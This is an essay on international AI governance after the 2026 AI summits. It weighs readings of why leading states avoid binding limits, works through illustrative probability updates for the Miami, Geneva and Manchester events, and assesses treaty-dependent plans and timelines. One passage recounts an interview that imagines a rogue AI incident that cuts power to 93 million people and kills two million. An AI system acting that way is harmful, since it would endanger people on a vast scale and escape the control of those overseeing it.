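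**The Miami G20 summit** is unlikely to do much to tell the readings apart. Trump is hosting it at a golf resort his family owns, according to *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos 2026). *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami* (1news.az) lists economic growth and security. The Americans have cut the working groups to four, and the one on innovation covers AI mostly as a source of productivity, according to *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (NDTV Profit). In July, sources told Patrick (2026) that Washington had hollowed out the agenda, as reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*.

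A summit text without limits would be about 97% likely on every reading, so it wouldn't help tell them apart. Failure to agree on any text would also be ambiguous, because it could result from the United States' exclusion of South Africa or from members' disagreement about Ukraine. Burnham plans to present his ideas at the summit, and the Americans' response might be more informative than the communiqué. If they agreed to work on the British AI Security Institute's technical standards, that would count slightly against the administration reading.

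**The Geneva summit** will come closest to isolating the effect of perceived danger, because the format and the US administration will be much the same as in New Delhi. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, and one of its two priorities is trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. A Swiss minister announced these plans at a UN conference in early July 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. If the final text mentions loss of control or severe risk, increased fear since the summer is a more likely cause than the host's original preferences.

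However, Switzerland also hopes to create stable processes for international dialogue, as NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reported. If governments founded a permanent secretariat in Geneva, they would be fixing the format at the same time, so a stronger text would fit the venue reading as well.

The American signature is the detail to watch. Trump's officials refused a Paris text that did not mention severe risk. If they endorsed a Geneva text that did, it would weaken the claim that this administration's hostility caused the retreat, though a text without any duties would still commit them to little.

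**The Manchester summit** is a better test of the forum, because its host wants an agreement. The Greek site ENIKOS, summarising Politico, reports that Britain's first task is to win agreement on technical standards for advanced AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan adds that the plan aims for internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk in developing and running AI, without halting its development. That would revive something like the Seoul thresholds. So the content of the compact matters more than the number of signatures. A threshold that obliged governments to act, or a right for outside experts to publish their findings about American and Chinese companies, would require concessions, unlike four principles that everyone already accepts.

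**A new US president** is the only event in the table that changes the American government. The election is on 7 November 2028, the Constitution bars Trump from a third elected term, and his successor takes office on 20 January 2029. The test depends on who wins, because a successor who shared Trump's views on AI would change little. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, so no AI summit can meet under the new president until 2029.

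If a new US government resumed work on thresholds, that would show that the Trump administration had caused the retreat from them. If it offered China a binding limit, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would count against the claim that any likely US government would refuse one.

### A worked update

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that before the 2026 talks someone assigned probabilities of 0.4 to refusal, 0.3 to venue and 0.3 to administration, ignoring the possibility that a treaty needs both a new forum and a new government. With three readings, the rule for likelihood ratios means multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the event on that reading, then dividing by the sum of the three products.

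Suppose Washington and Beijing then open an official dialogue with an incident channel, and that this had a probability of 0.3 on the refusal reading, 0.6 on the venue reading and 0.2 on the administration reading. Multiplying these by the current probability of each reading gives 0.12, 0.18 and 0.06, which add up to 0.36. Suppose next that the Manchester summit produces only a voluntary text, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 on the same three readings. This outcome is most likely on the refusal reading, because governments that refuse limits would sign little more than a voluntary text. It is a little less likely on the administration reading, since Britain and its allies might go further without Trump.

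| | Refusal | Venue | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **After the US–China dialogue** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| **After a voluntary text in Manchester** | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

After the dialogue, this person clearly favours the venue reading, but after Manchester they find the refusal reading equally likely. Two major diplomatic events have left them nearly as unsure between these readings as at the start, though less inclined to blame the administration.

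Rivals who reject every limit may still want a hotline, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. If the probability of the dialogue on the refusal reading is therefore 0.6 instead of 0.3, the first step gives 0.50 for refusal, 0.375 for venue and 0.125 for administration. The dialogue now favours refusal over administration and leaves the odds between refusal and venue unchanged. Manchester then raises refusal to 0.59, with venue at 0.28 and administration at 0.13.

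The conclusion depends on the disputed probability. If it is 0.45, the refusal and venue readings are equally likely after the dialogue, and a higher probability favours refusal. The higher figure seems closer to the truth, because a hotline requires almost nothing of each side, and the superpowers kept building weapons aimed at each other after they set theirs up.

Treating the two events as independent is also risky. If Washington and Beijing are already talking directly, someone who holds the venue reading might say that those talks are the forum that matters and that the G20 was never likely to achieve much. Raising the probability of a voluntary text on that reading from 0.5 to 0.7, while keeping the original figures for the dialogue, gives 0.36 for refusal, 0.48 for venue and 0.16 for administration, so venue keeps its lead. People can guard against this sort of adjustment by writing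 down what they expect from Manchester before November 2027.

Such disagreements over probabilities would matter much less for an event that required major concessions. Suppose that American and Chinese inspectors began visiting each other's largest data centres while Trump was still president, and that the probability of this was 0.02 under the refusal reading, 0.15 under the venue reading and 0.03 under the administration reading. The probability of the venue reading would then rise from 0.30 to 0.73. If the figure for refusal were doubled to 0.04, the venue reading would still reach 0.64.

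## How transition plans that count on a treaty should change

A transition plan is a published proposal for how humanity should get safely through the development of superintelligence. Some of these plans are treaty-dependent, meaning they fail or lose most of their value if governments don't agree on binding limits in time. How much such a plan should change depends on which reading of the summits is right and on which governments, forum and date the plan counts on.

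### What each plan needs from governments

The plan most closely tied to the summits dates from four months after Seoul, when ministers still meant to propose thresholds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrowed from the institutions that govern nuclear energy and proposed four for frontier AI:

1. National rules for the largest training runs. Developers would tell their government before starting one, and might later need its approval.
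2. An International AI Agency to harmonise those rules and monitor whether countries follow them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced AI chips.
4. A partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies to carry out frontier training runs.

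Belfield expected the agency to grow in phases. Governments would evaluate frontier models, link their AI safety institutes in a network, and then develop safeguards through the AI summits. Monitoring and trial inspections of data centres would follow. The plan stalled because neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit produced safeguards.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, does not depend on the summits. It would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. It would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than sixteen advanced chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a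 second in practice, sixteen of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone who stayed within the chip limit to avoid monitoring therefore could not quickly train a prohibited model.

The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. The halt could last decades. They concede that the political will for a halt does not exist yet, and present the draft as an end goal to reach in stages.

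*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, similarly proposes that countries first pass laws to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, then build international institutions to stop rivalry from undoing those laws. Another group of researchers, some of whom wrote Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, want manufacturers to stop making chips suited to training and switch to chips that can only run approved models. They think such a pause could last a decade or more. Governments would mostly have to monitor a few suppliers, though they would also need to find existing training chips that owners had not yet retired.

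Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps, with global cooperation last. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in this order, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else.

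Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined American legislation to slow development, but described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Under his proposals, as summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency would also set capability thresholds, and regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. This is close to what the Seoul ministers had in mind, but it would have legal force and apply in a single country. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and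 Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Some plans don't depend on a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely mainly on deterrence. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence before it succeeded, using cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage, they argue, should discourage both sides from trying to build superintelligence. Anthropic, in its scenarios for AI leadership in 2028, relies instead on democracies keeping their lead in computing power through export controls.

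| Plan | If the refusal reading is right | If the venue reading is right | If the administration reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Institutions built through the summits** (Belfield) | Keep the national rules; drop the expectation that they will grow into an agency that binds Washington and Beijing | Keep the institutions; move the work on safeguards to another forum | Keep the safety institutes working together; return to the summits if the next US government wants thresholds |
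| **Halt led by the US and China** (Scher and colleagues, ControlAI) | Change from a goal to a contingency plan for a scare; drop it if no scare would be enough | Keep nearly everything | Keep the design; lower the training limits to allow for a start in 2029 |
| **Company and national steps first** (Amodei) | Keep the first two steps; drop any reliance on the third | Keep the order flexible; start on the third step now | Keep the company steps; prepare laws that a new president would sign |
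| **Deterrence** (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Keep; add ways to tell sabotage from accidents | Change from the main safeguard to a backstop for an agreement | Keep as a stopgap until 2029 |

### If the leading states would refuse anywhere

The summits may show that governments would race to build AI even if they expected a catastrophe. In that case, a plan that depends on a treaty would not work, and its supporters should turn to what companies and individual countries can do. If governments might instead agree to a halt after a scare, supporters should have a plan for one ready.

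Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote the first US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk, are planning for such a scare. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris imagined a rogue AI incident that left 93 million people without power for a month and killed two million. He expects Trump would then meet Xi and have to make sure China stopped. But he said the technology to verify this confidently does not exist today. If he is right, treaty supporters need inspection methods more urgently than a better text.

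Harris also called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. That obstacle is smaller than it sounds, because Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on American and Soviet missile launchers by joint resolution, which takes only a simple majority in each chamber. Plans that call for a treaty could instead call for an agreement approved this way, although it would show less of the bipartisan support that makes an American promise credible.

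It is harder to say how much the United States could slow down without China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an introduction for the general public, josefely (2026) also argues that slowing down alone doesn't work.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work. They do this by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that American companies have proved, and sometimes stealing secrets. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to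 learn from, so the gap might hardly change. mtslive, in *America First*, similarly points out that the case for global coordination rests on the premise that China might otherwise overtake the United States.

This is a good argument for a slowdown but a poor one for a long halt. Suppose a developer takes four months to build each new generation of models with the help of the last. A 90-day wait would stretch that to about seven months, so four generations would take 28 months instead of 16. Amodei wants roughly that much extra time, since he thinks another year or two of alignment research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. But that extra year is also nearly as long as China's entire lag on ChinaTalk's higher estimate. If the United States stopped for a decade, Chinese developers would catch up without help and could pull ahead.

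If the refusal reading is right, Amodei's first two steps keep most of their value, but a plan for a decades-long halt loses nearly all of its value unless fear changes governments' minds. The national laws in the first part of *A Narrow Path* would still slow development for a while, but not for twenty years.

Deterrence would matter more without binding limits on AI, but the events of 2026 make it look more dangerous, because a government might mistake an accidental intrusion for sabotage and retaliate. Supporters of deterrence should therefore care at least as much as supporters of treaties do about making the US–China incident channel work.

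### If another forum could succeed

The venue reading counts against the third phase of Belfield's plan but not the rest. Government safety institutes could develop the safeguards themselves, or the US–China dialogue could take up the notification thresholds its specialists are discussing and extend them to training.

Countries outside the two leading states could also prepare a common position. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing before deployment and independent audits. These countries would also agree on red lines in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027. More than thirty political leaders have already backed closer coordination and an international AI agency.

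Governments would then arrive in Geneva with a text of their own, so the host's priorities would matter less. But a rule on market access covers only the models that companies sell. A developer could obey it while training a far more capable model for its own use, the kind that Amodei's waiting period is about.

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose loses almost nothing if the summits were the wrong forum, because it never depended on them. Its supporters should worry about the bargain instead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to use the threat of throttling its rival to encourage a mutual deal. American officials have the opposite worry, that an equal cap would let China catch up. Any limit has to favour one side or the other:

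- **An equal cap** stops both countries at the same level. Scher and colleagues, in the 2026 conference version of their proposal, list the loss of the American lead among its costs.
- **An equal slowdown** keeps the gap roughly as it is. Amodei says that pacing could work without sacrificing the American lead, and he would keep export controls while Washington negotiates.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. Trump also rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Anyone who starts on Amodei's third step now will need something to offer China. Chips are the obvious candidate, but Amodei rules them out. An equal cap would be easier for Beijing to accept but much harder for Washington.

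### If a treaty has to wait until 2029

If the current administration is the obstacle to a treaty, supporters might reasonably wait for a president who would discuss one. But waiting does more harm with AI than it did with nuclear weapons, because the limits become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues warn that, as algorithms improve, a model trained at their upper threshold when the agreement takes effect could be much more capable than one trained at that scale today.

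Suppose better methods each year triple what developers get from the same computing power. Three years after late 2025, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 27 times as much in late 2025, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than Belfield's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. To keep the cap's original effect, negotiators in early 2029 would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen chips of the 2025 type could complete a run of that size in a month, so negotiators would have to lower the permitted number of chips too.

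Scher and colleagues add that chips may spread to more countries and that the supply chain may become less concentrated, both of which would make verification harder. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* draws a similar conclusion from trade, where tariffs and export controls came too late to discipline American firms that already depended on China. It argues that governments can still shape the rules for AI because only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries are at the frontier, but that this opportunity is closing as commercial networks expand.

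A plan that aims for a treaty in 2029 should therefore schedule for earlier years all the work that doesn't need the president's signature. Researchers can test ways of telling from outside whether a chip is training a model or running one. Governments can register large groups of chips, and the new Congress can pay for inspectors, although Trump may veto a law that does more. Without this work, a willing president would inherit a proposal designed for the AI industry as it was in 2025.

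### The chance of a limit in time

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own. The weights are the worked example's results after the opening of the US–China dialogue. The other entries give the chance of a binding US–China limit by each date if the given reading is right.

| | Refusal | Venue | Administration | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
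| **Limit by end of 2028** | 1% | 10% | 2% | About 6% |
| **Limit by end of 2032** | 3% | 25% | 30% | About 19% |

Each total is the sum of the chances, each multiplied by its weight. For 2028 that is 0.33 × 1 + 0.50 × 10 + 0.17 × 2, or 5.7%. The venue reading contributes five of the 5.7 points, so nearly all the estimated chance of a limit during Trump's presidency depends on the claim that another forum can succeed. If a hotline is just as likely between rivals who refuse all limits, the other weights from that example apply (0.50, 0.375 and 0.125), and the totals fall to 4.5% and 15%.

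The 30% for the administration reading is generous, since a new president could revive the thresholds plan without accepting a limit. Replacing it with 10% lowers the 2032 total to 15%. The timetable is also tight. Oliver Guest estimates that talks would take about four years, so talks that began when the next president took office in January 2029 would end in January 2033, just too late to count toward the 2032 total. Talks that began in January 2027 would finish by the end of 2028 only if they took two years, his fastest case.

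These dates matter because progress may become too fast for diplomacy to keep up once AI systems can carry out AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for this range from 2028 to 2033, and think that superintelligence might follow within months or a couple of years. Some people expect these advances sooner. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* in November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

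To compare the two clocks, take someone whose median date is the end of 2028, at the early end of the experts' range:

| When automated AI research arrives | Probability | Chance that a limit already exists |
|---|---|---|
| **By end of 2028** | 50% | 3% |
| **2029 to 2032** | 25% | 12% |
| **After 2032** | 25% | 19% |

The 3% is about half of the 6% for 2028, since automated research could come at any point before then, and the 12% lies between the totals for the two dates. The overall chance that a limit comes first is 0.50 × 3% + 0.25 × 12% + 0.25 × 19%, or about 9%. For someone whose median is 2033, with probabilities of 20%, 25% and 55%, it is about 14%. Five extra years add only five percentage points because the chance of a treaty is low throughout.

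The calculation treats the timing of an agreement and the timing of automated AI research as independent, which they probably aren't. Seeing AI systems take over research might frighten governments into negotiating, which would raise the figure, or into racing harder. An agreement would also take time to work after leaders signed it, because inspectors would still have to find the chips. But a limit agreed shortly after research became automatic could still prevent some of what would follow.

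Given these figures, Belfield's plan has a serious problem, because he says its institutions "may take years or decades." That pace is normal for international institutions, as he thought, and the nuclear regime did take decades. But only his national rules and perhaps the chip agreement could be in place before the dates that many forecasters now give.

### When the alternatives look worse

Supporters of a halt can reply that a plan with a 9% chance may still be the best one available. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, create some openings for authoritarian governments, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry and markets, but they think it worth pursuing because racing to superintelligence would be worse. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises plans that end with people handing control to AI systems, and says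 that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows that avoids this and isn't at least as doomed.

If a patient will certainly die without an operation, a 9% chance of surviving it is a good reason to operate. But this reasoning holds only if the alternatives are nearly hopeless, and the two camps disagree about that. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely with enough care and time, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes this. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition comes from doubts about China and how much from confidence in his own methods. If a verified treaty became possible, only the doubts about China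 would give way.

The operation is also a misleading comparison, because people can pursue several plans at once. What each person has to decide is where the next year of work or million dollars should go. The value of work on a treaty is roughly

Δp × D

where Δp is how much the work raises the chance of a treaty in time, and D is how much such a treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of a treaty from 9% to 10%. With the same money it could make a domestic safety law ten points more likely to pass. Two people might judge the choice like this:

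| | Thinks alignment is very hard | Thinks careful building mostly works |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of catastrophe without a treaty** | 60% | 10% |
| **Chance of catastrophe with a treaty** | 10% | 5% |
| **Reduction in risk from the treaty campaign** | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| **Reduction in risk if the law passes** | 2 points | 3 points |
| **Reduction in risk from the campaign for the law** | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

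The pessimist should fund the treaty campaign and the optimist should fund the law, even though they agree about the chance of a treaty. They disagree about alignment, which no summit can settle. The summit record matters most to someone who sees the two options as nearly equal in value. If the pessimist concluded from Paris and New Delhi that the campaign would raise the chance of a treaty by only a third of a point, the campaign's value would fall to about 0.17 points, and the law would be the better use of the money.

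Even for a pessimist, the lack of good alternatives doesn't show that all effort should go into a treaty. The first efforts at something neglected usually achieve more than later ones, so a pessimist might fund the treaty campaign until its next million dollars did less good than the first million spent on the law. A bad attempt could also do harm. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), commented that slowing AI works only if countries do it together, and that a poor implementation can make things worse.

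Attempts that take little time or money need much less justification. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that no one should expect an AI treaty from them, but that it would be far more foolish not to test whether China was willing to discuss the pace of development. Even a 1% chance of success justifies a few days of officials' time. A campaign that takes up most of the safety movement's money and political attention for several years needs a much stronger case, particularly when legislators could act on public opinion at home without waiting for Beijing. In a poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast.

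Some work would be useful under nearly every transition plan and every reading of the summits. The employees' statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A register of advanced chips would help with Belfield's chip agreement, the halt that Scher and colleagues want, and American export controls. Evaluators who learn to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI would know what international inspectors need to ask for. If a deadly incident led Trump and Xi to talk, they would need all of these within weeks. Governments could still use them to enforce their own laws if no treaty came.
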